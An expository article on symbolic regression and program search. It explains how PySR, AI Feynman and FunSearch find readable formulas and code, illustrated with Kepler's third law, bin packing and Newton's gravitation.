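# Symbolic regression and program search: what human-readable results cost and how legible they stay

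## Equations and code as the output of a search

Symbolic regression is a branch of machine learning in which a computer searches for a formula that fits a set of data. The search has to find both the form of the formula and its constants. Program search similarly tries out many pieces of code and keeps the ones that score well on an automatic test. PySR and AI Feynman search for equations, while FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs. A person can read the results of both kinds of search. Training a large neural network instead produces a very long list of numbers. Such a network is called a black-box model because nobody can follow its workings by reading it.

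Scientists searched for equations by hand long before they had computers. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) gives two examples. Johannes Kepler found his third law of planetary motion by looking for patterns in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations. Planck's law of radiation began as a formula fitted to data, before any theory explained it.

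### One data set, two kinds of model

Kepler had these figures in 1618. Distances are in astronomical units, so the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1.

| Planet | Mean distance from the Sun, a | Time for one orbit, T (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.389 | 87.77 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 224.70 |
| Earth | 1 | 365.25 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 686.95 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 4,332.62 |
| Saturn | 9.510 | 10,759.2 |

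The usual machine learning approach to predicting T from a is to choose the model's form first and then fit its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A small neural network with one hidden layer of ten units has 31 weights, and training adjusts them until the network's curve passes close to all six points. Many different settings of the weights fit equally well, and no single weight means much on its own.

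Symbolic regression leaves the form of the equation open. The search can combine the variable a, constants of any size and a handful of operations. One formula it can produce is T = 362.4 × a^1.5054, which has a root-mean-square error of 2.4 days on the six planets.

Both models fit, but a reader can interpret and correct only the formula. An astronomer who sees 1.5054 will suspect 3/2, and the 362.4 looks like the length of the Earth's year, since a is 1 for the Earth. Putting in the rounder values gives T = 365.25 × a^1.5, which is Kepler's law. It fits Kepler's own table worse, with a typical error of 19 days. Nearly all of that error comes from Saturn, whose distance Kepler had slightly too small. But the rounder formula does better on Neptune, which Kepler didn't know about. Neptune takes about 60,190 days to go round the Sun; Kepler's law gives about 60,220 and the fitted constants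 give about 60,860. A reader can't see a similar correction in the network's 31 weights, and the six data points don't constrain its curve beyond Saturn.

Kepler's data are a favorable test of the method because a short, nearly exact law describes them. *TensorFlow Enabled Genetic Programming* (2017) calls the third law a classic regression test for machine learning, and researchers still use it. In *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026), a symbolic method recovered the law from the orbits of 13 planets and dwarf planets. This result shows that the search works, but it is weaker evidence that the method can make discoveries, because someone had already picked out the two variables that matter.

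### Trees, size and the trade-off with accuracy

Inside the computer a formula usually takes the shape of an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. Kepler's law looks like this:

```
          ×
        /   \
   365.25    ^
            / \
           a   1.5
```

Read from the bottom of the tree, Kepler's law raises a to the power 1.5, then multiplies the result by 365.25. The tree has five nodes: ×, 365.25, ^, a and 1.5. The number of nodes is the most common measure of a formula's complexity and the default in PySR. Cranmer gives the example of 3.2 + x₁, which has size 3. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2021) counts operators, input variables and constants, which also gives five for Kepler's law.

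The node count depends on how one writes the formula. For example, 365.25 × √(a × a × a) gives the same answer for every planet and has eight nodes. The count also doesn't reflect how familiar the reader is with each function. Cranmer lets PySR's users choose how much each operator adds to the complexity score because a dilogarithm (a special function) may look commonplace to a particle physicist and very odd to someone who studies fluids.

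Searching over expression trees is hard partly because there are so many. With four operations that each take two inputs, and only two choices for each leaf (the variable or a constant), there are 256 trees of five nodes and about 1.8 billion of fifteen, even before choosing values for the constants. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) also points out that changing one + into a × can alter the output catastrophically. The gradual adjustment that trains a neural network therefore does not work on the form of an expression, though it does work on the constants once the form is fixed.

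Small formulas tend to fit badly and large ones tend to fit well, so a search usually has to weigh accuracy against size. Here are four candidates for Kepler's data, with constants that give each the best fit it can manage:

| Formula for T | Nodes | Typical error (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,743 | 1 | 3,874 |
| 1,041 × a | 3 | 769 |
| 1,165 × a − 818 | 5 | 481 |
| 362.4 × a^1.5054 | 5 | 2.4 |

Nobody has a reason to pick 1,165 × a − 818, because the power law is the same size and far more accurate. Each of the other formulas is the most accurate candidate at its size. Together they make up the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and simplicity. PySR returns a list like this, with the most accurate expression it has found at each level of complexity, and the user chooses from it. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) also describes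 an alternative, which is to cap the complexity and look for the best fit under the cap. Either way, the search needs some pressure towards small results, because evolved formulas and programs tend to bloat, growing without a matching gain in score.

Cranmer argues that scientists adopt equations that balance accuracy with simplicity, and that someone who only wants accuracy could use other kinds of machine learning. Whether accuracy requires those other kinds is disputed.

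### The artifact and the system that found it

The equation or program that a search returns is its artifact. The artifact can be much easier or harder to follow than the system that found it.

*TNLearn* (2026) describes a search in which a large language model is given some of the better expressions found so far and proposes a new one. An evaluator then fits the coefficients with a standard numerical optimiser and scores the result. The system outputs the best expression it has found, with its coefficients filled in. Nobody can trace why the language model suggested a particular sine or square, but the formula itself contains no language model and could be worked out on paper.

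FunSearch searches for programs. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) describes it as a language model with fixed weights that writes candidate programs and an evaluator that scores them. The evaluator automatically runs each candidate and returns a number. People write the fixed part of the program, called the skeleton, and the search may change only the part inside it.

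Because the search outputs an equation or a program, a reader can check the result without trusting, or even knowing, what produced it. But a run of the symbolic regression tool PySR ends with formulas and their errors, without the explanation Kepler could have given of how he came to his law. Anyone who wants to know why a formula holds has to work that out afterwards.

### Readable, predictable, explained

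Most papers on the subject call a model like this "interpretable", and they do not agree on what the word means. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to measure it. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions the habit of calling linear models interpretable and deep networks not. Three narrower words do better here:

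- An artifact is *readable* if a competent reader can follow each of its steps.
- It is *predictable* if a reader can say what it will do without running it.
- It is *explained* if a reader knows why it works and can reuse the idea elsewhere.

Legibility is the general word for how far an artifact is all of these. The levels come apart easily, as two lines of code show:

```
while n > 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
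```

A program can be easy to read but hard to predict or explain. One example is a loop that halves n if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until n reaches 1. Each step is simple arithmetic, but the code gives a reader no way to foresee that the loop takes 10 steps from 26 and 18 from 28, but 111 from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way. Mathematicians have worked since the 1930s to explain why the loop should reach 1, which is known as the Collatz problem, and it remains unexplained.

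Herrmann and Pallez discuss a scheduling rule that orders the jobs waiting for a computing cluster by the score log₁₀(r) × n + 870 × log₁₀(s), where r is the time at which a job arrives, n the number of machines it needs and s its size. A job's score is easy to compute, but it is much harder to see from the formula why this ordering should keep delays short, or why the constant is 870. Herrmann and Pallez call the expression readable and say that it allows some intuition, but that this does not make it easy to interpret.

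In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) define a method as interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". This is the predictable level. They measured it by showing a handful of volunteers examples from several groups of pictures, asking them to assign new pictures to those groups, and recording how often they were right and how long they took. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls a model with the same property "simulatable", meaning that a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

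Herrmann and Pallez then apply the definition in a more demanding way, asking whether someone who looked at a program for bin packing would have foreseen that it beats BestFit. Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins as possible, and BestFit is a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. A reader could correctly predict which bin the program puts each item in without knowing whether the program is any good. Foreseeing that it does well requires some understanding of why it works, which belongs with the explained level. That level fits their description of an interesting idea: it gives insight into why a method works, people can communicate it without the code, and it can guide the design of new methods.

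From 1619 anyone could use Kepler's third law to predict an orbital period, but nobody could correctly explain why it held until Newton derived it from gravitation in 1687. The law is therefore an awkward case for the view in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) that we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its output correctly.

Neither the form nor the size of a model guarantees that people can interpret it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested people on several kinds of model and found decision trees easier to follow than neural networks, but it acknowledges that a small network may be more interpretable than a very large tree. La Cava and colleagues call simplicity a proxy for interpretability, since a simple model may still be impossible to interpret, or wrong.

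### From genetic programming to language models

Equation search by computer began in the 1970s and 1980s. Cranmer describes BACON, an early program that used rules of thumb to search expression trees and recovered simple laws of physics from idealised data.

Genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book, needed fewer assumptions about the form of the answer. The computer starts with a population of random trees and scores each one. The better trees produce offspring by swapping branches with one another or by randomly changing a node, the worst are discarded, and the cycle repeats. Koza's trees represented programs in general, and La Cava and colleagues note that he introduced symbolic regression as one application of the method. Equation search and program search therefore have a common origin, though they later developed separately.

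*AutoSR* (2026) traces symbolic regression from Koza through Schmidt and Lipson to AI Feynman and PySR. In 2009, Schmidt and Lipson searched experimental data for quantities that stay constant. Their tool Eureqa helped make the approach practical on noisy measurements. Eureqa is now closed-source, and Cranmer reports that it has fallen out of common use in the sciences.

Programs were harder to search for than equations. Herrmann and Pallez explain that random swaps and changes usually confined the search to narrow families of code that experts had defined in advance. A language model trained on a great deal of code can propose a much wider range of changes, and FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, used one in place of the random changes. Researchers have since begun using language models to search for equations too. *Deliberate Evolution* classes these methods as a third paradigm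 of symbolic regression, and *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* describes the field as moving from pure search towards a mixture of search and prior knowledge.

The search systems have thus become more opaque, while their outputs are still equations and code. This leaves open whether limiting a search to readable results sacrifices performance that a black-box model would have achieved, and whether people can still understand those results as harder problems require longer equations and programs.

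## How PySR and AI Feynman search for equations

PySR and AI Feynman both search for a short formula when there are too many possible formulas to try them all. PySR uses genetic programming, which creates new formulas from the ones that fit well. AI Feynman tries to split the problem into pieces small enough to solve directly.

### How many formulas there are

The number of possible formulas grows even faster with size when there are many variables. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) uses Newton's law of gravitation as its worked example. The law gives the force between two bodies in terms of nine quantities: the gravitational constant G, two masses, and three coordinates for each body.

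```
F = G × m1 × m2 / ((x2 − x1)² + (y2 − y1)² + (z2 − z1)²)
```

If the only operations are +, −, × and ÷, each square must be written as a product, and the tree for this law has 29 nodes, with 14 operations and 15 leaves. A tree with 14 two-input operations can take 2,674,440 shapes. Each operation can be any of the four and each leaf any of the nine variables, so there are 2,674,440 × 4¹⁴ × 9¹⁵ possible trees of this size, or about 1.5 × 10²⁹. The table gives the same count for smaller trees.

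| Nodes | Trees with one variable and a constant | Trees with nine variables | Time to try the nine-variable trees at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 256 | 23,328 | well under a millisecond |
| 9 | 114,688 | 212 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 15 | 1.8 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 days |
| 21 | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 17,500 years |
| 29 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 4.7 trillion years |

Many of these trees are the same formula written in a different order, and the correct law appears more than once, so a search could find it before checking every 29-node tree. But it would first have to check all the smaller trees, which alone would take about 36 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

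The count also leaves out the values of constants. Cranmer points out that if a formula can contain any real number, there are uncountably many candidates. He also cites a proof that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Practical tools therefore use shortcuts that tend to work but don't guarantee finding the best formula.

### PySR: breeding formulas

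PySR evolves several populations of formulas independently, which lets it spread the work over many processor cores. Cranmer's 2023 paper uses 40 populations of 1,000 formulas, and every formula begins as a random tree of three nodes. The defaults have since changed, and PySR's *API Reference* lists 31 populations of 27.

Within a population, PySR holds tournaments to decide which formulas reproduce. It draws 12 formulas at random (15 under the current defaults) and ranks them by loss, which measures how badly each fits the data. The best of the 12 wins with probability 0.9. If it doesn't win, the next best has the same chance, so the second-best formula wins about 9% of the time and the third-best about 1%. A mediocre formula that contains one useful piece can therefore still pass it on.

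PySR then copies the winner and mutates the copy. A mutation may nudge a constant, swap one operation for another, add a node, or replace a branch with a single variable or constant. Very rarely, it discards the whole tree and starts again. For Kepler's data, the best three-node formula for the length of a planet's year was 1,041 × a. A mutation that adds a node at the leaf a might turn this into 1,041 × a^1.2, which has the right form but the wrong constants.

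Instead of mutating one winner, PySR occasionally swaps branches between two, which is called crossover. For example, starting from x² + sin(y) and 3 / (z + 1), it could exchange sin(y) for z + 1 and produce x² + (z + 1) and 3 / sin(y). Crossover accounts for 1% of the changes in Cranmer's paper and about 2.6% under the current defaults.

The new formula replaces the oldest member of the population, whereas a simpler algorithm would replace the worst. Cranmer took this idea from research on the automatic design of neural networks. A formula that scored well early can't stay in the population indefinitely just because nothing has beaten it, so the population is less likely to converge too soon on one kind of formula.

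The 2023 algorithm also includes simulated annealing, which accepts harmful mutations more readily early in the search than later. A mutation that raises the loss is kept with probability exp(−increase / (α × T)), where the "temperature" T falls from 1 towards 0 and α is a constant set to 0.1. A mutation that raises the loss by 0.1 has a 37% chance of being kept at T = 1 and a chance of about 1 in 22,000 at T = 0.1. Cranmer reports that annealing can speed up the search significantly, but the current version of PySR leaves it off by default.

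#### Evolving, simplifying, fitting constants

After a long run of mutations and crossovers, PySR simplifies the surviving formulas with a few rules of algebra and then fits their constants. Cranmer presents this cycle of evolving, simplifying and optimising as the most distinctive part of the algorithm.

Fitting the constants matters because a formula with the right form can still have a large error if its numbers are wrong. On Kepler's six planets, a^1.5 has the correct exponent, but without the 365.25 in front, its typical error is about 4,730 days. The single number 2,743 would beat it in a tournament, with an error of 3,874 days. PySR fits constants with a standard numerical method, BFGS by default, which adjusts all the constants in a formula together to reduce the error. Given 1,041 × a^1.2, such a method can change the constants to 362.4 and 1.5054 and bring the error down to 2.4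 days.

Constants are still a problem for the field as a whole. In *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, Aldeia (2025) lists hard-to-optimise parameters among the field's long-standing challenges, and finds that better fitting improves accuracy, with trade-offs in running time and formula size.

PySR simplifies expressions only occasionally because it can reach some good formulas by mutating a redundant one. For example, x × x − x × x equals 0, and a program that simplified after every mutation would reduce it to 0. Without that simplification, the next mutation might change one x to y and give x × x − x × y, which may be useful.

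#### A penalty that follows the crowd

PySR penalizes formulas whose complexity has recently been common in the population. In a tournament, it multiplies a formula's loss by exp(c), where c is a scaled count of recent formulas of the same complexity. The more usual way to discourage large formulas is to add a fixed penalty to the loss for every node.

Suppose c is 0.5 at size 15, where the population has many formulas, and 0.1 at size 7, where it has fewer. A formula of size 15 with a loss of 1.0 then competes as if its loss were 1.65. A formula of size 7 with a loss of 1.3 competes as if its loss were 1.44, so it wins despite fitting worse. If small formulas were more common, they would receive the larger penalty instead. The penalty is meant to keep formulas of every size in the search, up to a maximum that is now 30 nodes by default.

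Cranmer chose this design because a search can commit early to the wrong form and then make only small repairs to it. A steady supply of small formulas gives the search new starting points. He offers only an impression as evidence, writing that the penalty "qualitatively seems to help".

PySR keeps a "hall of fame", which records the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity. After each round, it copies some of these formulas back into the populations and moves other formulas between populations. In the 2023 settings, each of these steps replaces about 5% of a population. The search returns the hall of fame, and removing every formula that is no more accurate than a simpler one leaves the Pareto front.

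### Picking one formula from the list

PySR has a default rule for choosing a single formula from the list. Printing the model shows which formula the rule has selected, according to PySR's *Features and Options*.

The rule has two parts. PySR first discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest loss on the list. From those that remain it takes the one with the highest score, where the score is the drop in the logarithm of the loss for each unit of added complexity:

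```
score = (ln(previous loss) − ln(loss)) / (complexity − previous complexity)
```

Here is the calculation for a list of four formulas.

| Complexity | Loss | Score | Loss at most 1.5 × 0.09 = 0.135? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | no |
| 3 | 4 | ln(10 / 4) / 2 = 0.46 | no |
| 5 | 0.1 | ln(4 / 0.1) / 2 = 1.84 | yes |
| 9 | 0.09 | ln(0.1 / 0.09) / 4 = 0.03 | yes |

Only the formulas of size 5 and size 9 pass the cutoff, and PySR selects the size 5 formula because it has the higher score. The largest formula's four extra nodes reduce the loss by only a tenth.

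The cutoff can exclude the formula with the highest score. If the formula of size 9 had a loss of 0.06, the limit would be 0.09, and the loss of the formula of size 5 would exceed it. PySR would then select the formula of size 9, although its score would be only 0.13. The default loss is the mean squared error, so by allowing a loss 1.5 times as large, PySR by default accepts a typical error up to about 22% larger for a shorter formula. The user can also have PySR select by score alone or accuracy alone, or can pick any formula from the list.

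Cranmer tested PySR and five other tools on nine laws that scientists originally found from data, including Kepler's third law, Hubble's law and the ideal gas law. Each tool had five runs at each law, with up to an hour on eight processor cores per run. PySR found seven of the laws in all five runs but never found the other two, Planck's law and the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen.

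PySR succeeded in 35 of 45 runs and the next best tool, DSR, in 22. But 17 of DSR's 23 failures were runs that crashed or returned no usable formula, and Cranmer acknowledges that an author is more likely to have a stable setup for his own software. He also counted a run as a success if the true law appeared anywhere on the list of candidate formulas. The test therefore measures how often the search found the law, not how often the default rule would have picked it from the list.

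### AI Feynman: splitting the problem

AI Feynman takes its name from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, which supplied its test problems. Udrescu and Tegmark designed it around properties that physical formulas often have and arbitrary ones mostly lack. The quantities in physical formulas have units, and parts of the formulas are often simple polynomials. Some formulas depend on two positions only through the distance between them, and many can be split into factors or terms that share no variables. AI Feynman tests for such properties one after another. Each time it finds one, it reduces the problem to a smaller one and starts again.

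Its gravitation example starts with a table of numbers: nine columns of inputs and one for the force, with no hint of the formula.

AI Feynman begins with dimensional analysis, which uses the fact that both sides of a physical equation must have the same units. It writes the units of each quantity as a list of whole numbers (the powers of the meter, second, kilogram, kelvin and volt) and solves a set of linear equations to find combinations in which the units cancel. For gravitation this leaves six inputs: the ratio of the masses, a = m2 / m1, and the other five coordinates divided by x1, which are b to f in the formula below. The force, divided by G × m1² / x1², also becomes a pure number. The unknown formula is now

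```
a / ((b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²)
```

though the program does not know this yet.

Next it tries to fit a polynomial of degree four or less, which only requires solving a system of linear equations. That fails here because the formula is a ratio. It also tries brute force, testing every possible formula in order of length. It writes each formula as a string with operations after their inputs, so that x + y becomes xy+ and no brackets are needed. With s symbols to choose from, there are sⁿ strings of length n. The six-variable formula above takes about 23 symbols, which is too long to find this way. Udrescu and Tegmark estimate that a 16-symbol formula in their tests, with only two variables, would have needed two years.

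#### What the neural network is for

At this point AI Feynman trains a neural network to predict the output from the inputs. The next tests use the network to estimate the unknown function at points that are not in the table, but the network is not part of the answer.

The program tests whether the output depends on c and d only through their difference by adding the same amount to both and checking whether the output changes. The table is unlikely to contain two rows that differ in exactly this way, but the network can estimate the output for any pair of values. If the change is less than seven times the network's error, the program replaces c and d with a single variable. It makes similar checks for sums, products and ratios. In the gravitation example, it finds two such differences, g = c − d and h = e − f, which leaves four variables.

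It then tests whether the function is separable, meaning that it is a product or a sum of two parts with no variables in common. If f is such a product, f(x, y) must equal f(x, k) × f(m, y) / f(m, k) for any fixed values m and k. For example, with f = 3xy², m = 2 and k = 1, the function at x = 5 and y = 4 is 240, and the right-hand side is 15 × 96 / 6, which is also 240. For f = x + y, the same test gives 6 × 6 / 3 = 12, but the true value is 9, so x + y isn't a product of this kind.

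The gravitation formula passes the separability test, with a in one factor and b, g and h in the other, so AI Feynman can solve for each factor separately. The first factor is just a, which a polynomial fit finds immediately. The second is 1 / ((b − 1)² + g² + h²), which isn't a polynomial. But the program routinely tries transformations such as squares, logarithms and inverses, and the inverse of this factor is a polynomial of degree two. AI Feynman fits that polynomial, multiplies the two factors together and puts the units back.

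The whole process took about 100 minutes, compared with the trillions of years in the earlier table. But it needed a million data points and failed if the noise in the data exceeded about one part in 100,000. Both limits exist because the network has to be very accurate for the tests to be reliable.

#### The comparison with Eureqa

Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and compared it with Eureqa, a commercial genetic search program that they considered its best competitor. AI Feynman found all 100. Eureqa found 71 according to the paper's abstract and tables, but 68 according to its conclusions. The result is a clear enough record of where the field stood around 2020, but it favors AI Feynman because Udrescu and Tegmark had adjusted the program using these same equations.

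A fairer test used 20 harder equations, chosen after the settings were fixed. AI Feynman solved 90% of them and Eureqa 15%. A later paper from the AI Feynman group gives 85% for the first version on this set, still far above Eureqa's 15%.

Only about seven of the 100 solutions in the published tables involve a step that relies on the neural network, since dimensional analysis and brute force solved most of the others, often in under half a minute. When Udrescu and Tegmark switched dimensional analysis off, the program relied much more on the network and still solved 93 of the 100.

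All of these equations were known in advance, and the main tests used clean data. Cranmer adds that the data set supplies physical constants such as G as if they were measured inputs. A scientist discovering the law would have to find the constant along with the equation.

### What the second version added

In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) aimed to make the method less fragile. The first version accepted a formula when its error fell below a fixed threshold. The second keeps a Pareto front, as PySR does, and measures both complexity and error in bits.

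The measure of complexity is description length, roughly the number of bits it takes to write a formula down. If a formula uses n different symbols a total of k times, the symbols take k × log₂(n) bits. The classical formula for kinetic energy, m × v × v / 2, uses four different symbols (m, v, × and /) six times, which takes 12 bits. The number 2 adds log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 bits, for a total of 13.6.

Description length distinguishes simple constants from awkward ones, which a count of nodes does not. A fraction p / q takes log₂((1 + p) × q) bits, so the 3/2 in Kepler's law takes 3 bits. An arbitrary real number such as the fitted exponent 1.5054 takes about 31, because the measure counts its decimals down to about the ninth place. The program therefore tries rounding constants to zero, whole numbers and fractions, much as an astronomer might replace 1.5054 with 3/2 by eye, and it keeps any rounded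 version that belongs on the front.

Measuring errors in bits also changes which fit looks best. When a large error doubles, describing it takes about one more bit, while its square quadruples, so a few bad data points influence the fit much less. In one demonstration with outliers, minimising the squared error gave constants of 0.89 and 1.056 where the true values were both 1, and minimising the errors in bits recovered the true values.

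Kepler's table shows the effect as well. By squared error, the fitted formula 362.4 × a^1.5054 beats Kepler's law, because the law is 47 days out for Saturn. But the law comes closer for Venus, Earth, Mars and Jupiter. Measured in bits, its average error is lower, so the law is both simpler and more accurate and would push the fitted formula off the front. (Earth helps a great deal here, since the 365.25 is the length of its year and the match is exact.)

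The second version also recognises more kinds of structure. It measures how the network's output responds to small changes in each input, which can reveal that several variables act only through some combination of them, even before it has found that combination. One test was to find the formula for adding four velocities in special relativity. The program found that the first two enter only as (v1 + v2) / (1 + v1 × v2), in units where the speed of light is 1, and replaced them with a single velocity. It then combined that velocity with the third in the same way, which left two variables, and a brute-force search could find the rest of the formula.

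The second version of AI Feynman improved most in its tolerance of noise. It solved 73 of the 100 Feynman equations at a noise level of 0.1. The first version solved none at that level and 39 at 0.01. The second version also solved all 12 new equations chosen for their modular structure, while the first solved five. On the 20 harder equations, the success rate rose only from 85% to 90%.

A short formula is not always one a person would choose. Given data on kinetic energy, the program returned four formulas, including the classical mv² / 2, Einstein's exact formula, and mc² × (1 / cos(v / c) − 1). The cosine has no physical meaning here, but the formula is on the Pareto front because it approximates Einstein's better than mv² / 2 does and is shorter than the exact version. In another test, on electron positions in a hydrogen atom, the program selected cos(cos θ) over the correct cos² θ. Once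 constants are adjusted, the two differ by at most about 0.02, and cos(cos θ) takes fewer symbols when cosine and multiplication are the only operations available. A reader can follow both wrong formulas step by step, but would be misled by looking for a reason behind the cosines.

### Why splitting works in physics and where it fails

Splitting a formula shortens the search so much because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With 15 symbols, there are about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ strings of length 14. If the formula splits into two halves of length 7 that the program can solve separately, it has to try at most 342 million strings. Even a very long formula can be easy to find if it splits several times.

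Physical formulas often do split into simpler parts, and some of their structure has a familiar explanation. The force between two bodies can't depend on where we place the coordinate origin, so positions have to enter as differences. Units rule out most other combinations. Udrescu and Tegmark say it remains controversial why these properties are so common in general, but the method only requires that a formula have them.

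Where they are absent, it loses its main advantage. Udrescu and Tegmark also ran AI Feynman on a set of formulas that someone had composed rather arbitrarily from elementary functions. It found 66.7% of them and Eureqa 48.9%, a much narrower lead than on the physics equations. They attribute the drop to the lack of symmetry and separability in these formulas. One of the second version's failures shows where the process stops:

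```
α³ × e^(−α) × cos α × sin α × (cos α × sin² α − 1) × (β − 5)
```

The program correctly separated the part with α from the part with β. But the tests for structure apply only to functions of several variables, and the part with α has just one variable. Only brute force was left, and the expression was too long for brute force to find.

The program can also miss structure that exists. Its first version failed on two of the 20 harder equations. One was a formula for the power of gravitational waves, which dimensional analysis had reduced to a² × (1 + a) / b⁵ times a constant. This is plainly separable, but the fifth power made the values range so widely that the neural network wasn't accurate enough to detect the separability. Brute force would have needed about 100 times the age of the universe to find the other equation, although Udrescu and Tegmark note that adding one symbol for squaring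 and using different electrical units would have made it quick to find. So a problem's difficulty depends partly on the symbols and units people choose.

It depends even more on their choice of variables. If someone has already computed the distance r between the two bodies, the law of gravitation becomes G × m1 × m2 / (r × r), which has 9 nodes instead of the 29 in the version with coordinates. According to *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), automated symbolic regression still relies on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinate system, and it has trouble telling fundamental effects apart from noise and small perturbations. An AI Feynman search reportedly recovered the orbit of Mars from Kepler's own tables, but the researchers had built prior knowledge of the problem into the search.

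PySR can work on any data set for which it can compute a loss, even if the formula doesn't split into simpler parts. It also fits real constants, which the first AI Feynman could do only in limited ways. But genetic search can be misled because a more accurate formula isn't necessarily closer in form to the right one, as Udrescu and Tegmark point out in their discussion of Eureqa. If the true law is a ratio, the numerator and denominator may each fail to fit the data alone, so selection doesn't favor keeping either one until the search has found both. A fairly accurate formula of the wrong form can spread through the population instead. When AI Feynman correctly removes a variable, by contrast, the remaining problem is easier. Udrescu and Tegmark expected a combination of the two approaches to outperform both, and the Pareto front in their second version was a step in that direction.

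### Formulas proposed by a language model

In the kind of loop that *TNLearn* describes, a language model proposes the formulas, whereas PySR generates them by random mutation. PySR's mutations ignore what the variables mean, so columns named "distance" and "orbital period" are treated the same as x and y. A language model trained on physics textbooks may suggest the power 3/2 at once. This could save a great deal of searching, but it makes success on a famous law hard to interpret, because the model may have reproduced the law from its training text. The approach can also be combined with evolution. PySR now accepts a list of guesses, which it feeds into the populations as the search runs, and either a person or a language model could supply them. PySR's home page also offers a file of instructions for AI agents that operate the tool. When an agent uses PySR this way, the language model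 sets up the search, and PySR still finds the formula by mutation and selection.

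## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, evolve code much as PySR evolves formulas, except that a language model writes the new candidates.

### The skeleton and the open function

A FunSearch run starts with two pieces of code from the user, an evaluator and a first version of the program, which can be trivial (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). The user usually writes most of this program as a skeleton and leaves a single function for FunSearch to improve.

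Online bin packing shows how this works. Items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. The skeleton amounts to a short loop:

```
for each arriving item:
    fitting = the bins with enough room for it
    scores  = heuristic(item, fitting)       # the open function
    put the item in the bin with the highest score
```

Only `heuristic` may change. It takes the item's size and the room left in each bin, and returns a score for every bin. The search started from BestFit, written here as one line of code that scores each bin by minus the gap the item would leave.

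Suppose two partly full bins each hold up to 100 units, and an item of size 30 arrives. The table compares BestFit with a made-up rule that takes off another 50 points if the item would leave a gap of 1 to 9 units, since few items would fit in it.

| Bin | Room left | Gap after the item | BestFit's score | Made-up rule's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 2 | −2 | −52 |
| B | 45 | 15 | −15 | −15 |
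| New bin | 100 | 70 | −70 | −70 |

BestFit puts the item in A, and the made-up rule puts it in B. If items of size 32 and 15 come next, the made-up rule fills both bins exactly, while BestFit has to open a new bin for the last item. But if the next item has size 45 instead, BestFit fits it into B and the made-up rule has to open a new bin. One short list of items isn't enough to tell which rule is better, so the evaluator has to try many lists.

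A skeleton also limits which programs FunSearch can find. This one excludes any program that holds an item back until the next few arrive. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept the restriction because it lets the model concentrate on the hardest part to write. Without a skeleton, the model would also have to reproduce the familiar parts, and a mistake in any of them could break the whole program.

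### Scoring and storing the programs

The evaluator runs each new program on a set of inputs and combines the results into one number, such as their mean. It discards programs that run out of time or memory or return invalid output. For bin packing, Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many bins a rule used beyond a lower bound on the number needed. If the bound is 100 bins and the rule uses 104, the excess is 4%.

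The remaining programs go into a database, which FunSearch divides into separate populations called islands. Within an island, it groups programs whose scores match on every input. To choose a program for the next round, it picks a group with probability proportional to exp(score / T), then picks a program from that group.

T is a temperature, as in PySR's annealing, and a lower T favors high-scoring groups more strongly. T falls as the island fills up and then returns to its starting value, so the search alternates between sampling widely from the population and concentrating on its best programs.

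FunSearch groups programs with identical scores, and when it picks a program from a group, it favors shorter ones, measured in characters. This is its main pressure against bloat, but the pressure is mild because a short program can't make up for a worse score.

### The prompt and the model's proposal

FunSearch next draws two programs from one island and sorts them by score. It writes them into a prompt as versions 0 and 1 of the same function, followed by the first line of version 2 with nothing under it. With the two bin-packing rules above, the prompt would look roughly like this:

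```
def heuristic_v0(item, bins):
    return -(bins - item)

def heuristic_v1(item, bins):
    gap = bins - item
    return -gap - 50 * ((gap > 0) & (gap < 10))

def heuristic_v2(item, bins):
```

The language model continues the text by writing the missing function. Because the versions are ordered from worse to better, a natural continuation is an even better one. Showing two programs also lets the model combine ideas from both. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs worked better than one, with diminishing returns beyond two.

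FunSearch used Codey, a Google model for writing code, with no extra training on these problems. A run needed on the order of a million samples, so the researchers chose a fast model over a slower one that would have written better code. They doubt that the model makes much use of the prompt's information about the problem. They think it mainly supplies varied, syntactically correct programs, and the evaluator picks out the few that contain an interesting idea.

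### Islands and resets

FunSearch adds each new program to the island its two parents came from, so each island's population evolves separately. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with only the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This avoids spending computing time for the rest of the run on a population stuck with a poor approach, while the surviving islands can continue to develop different ones.

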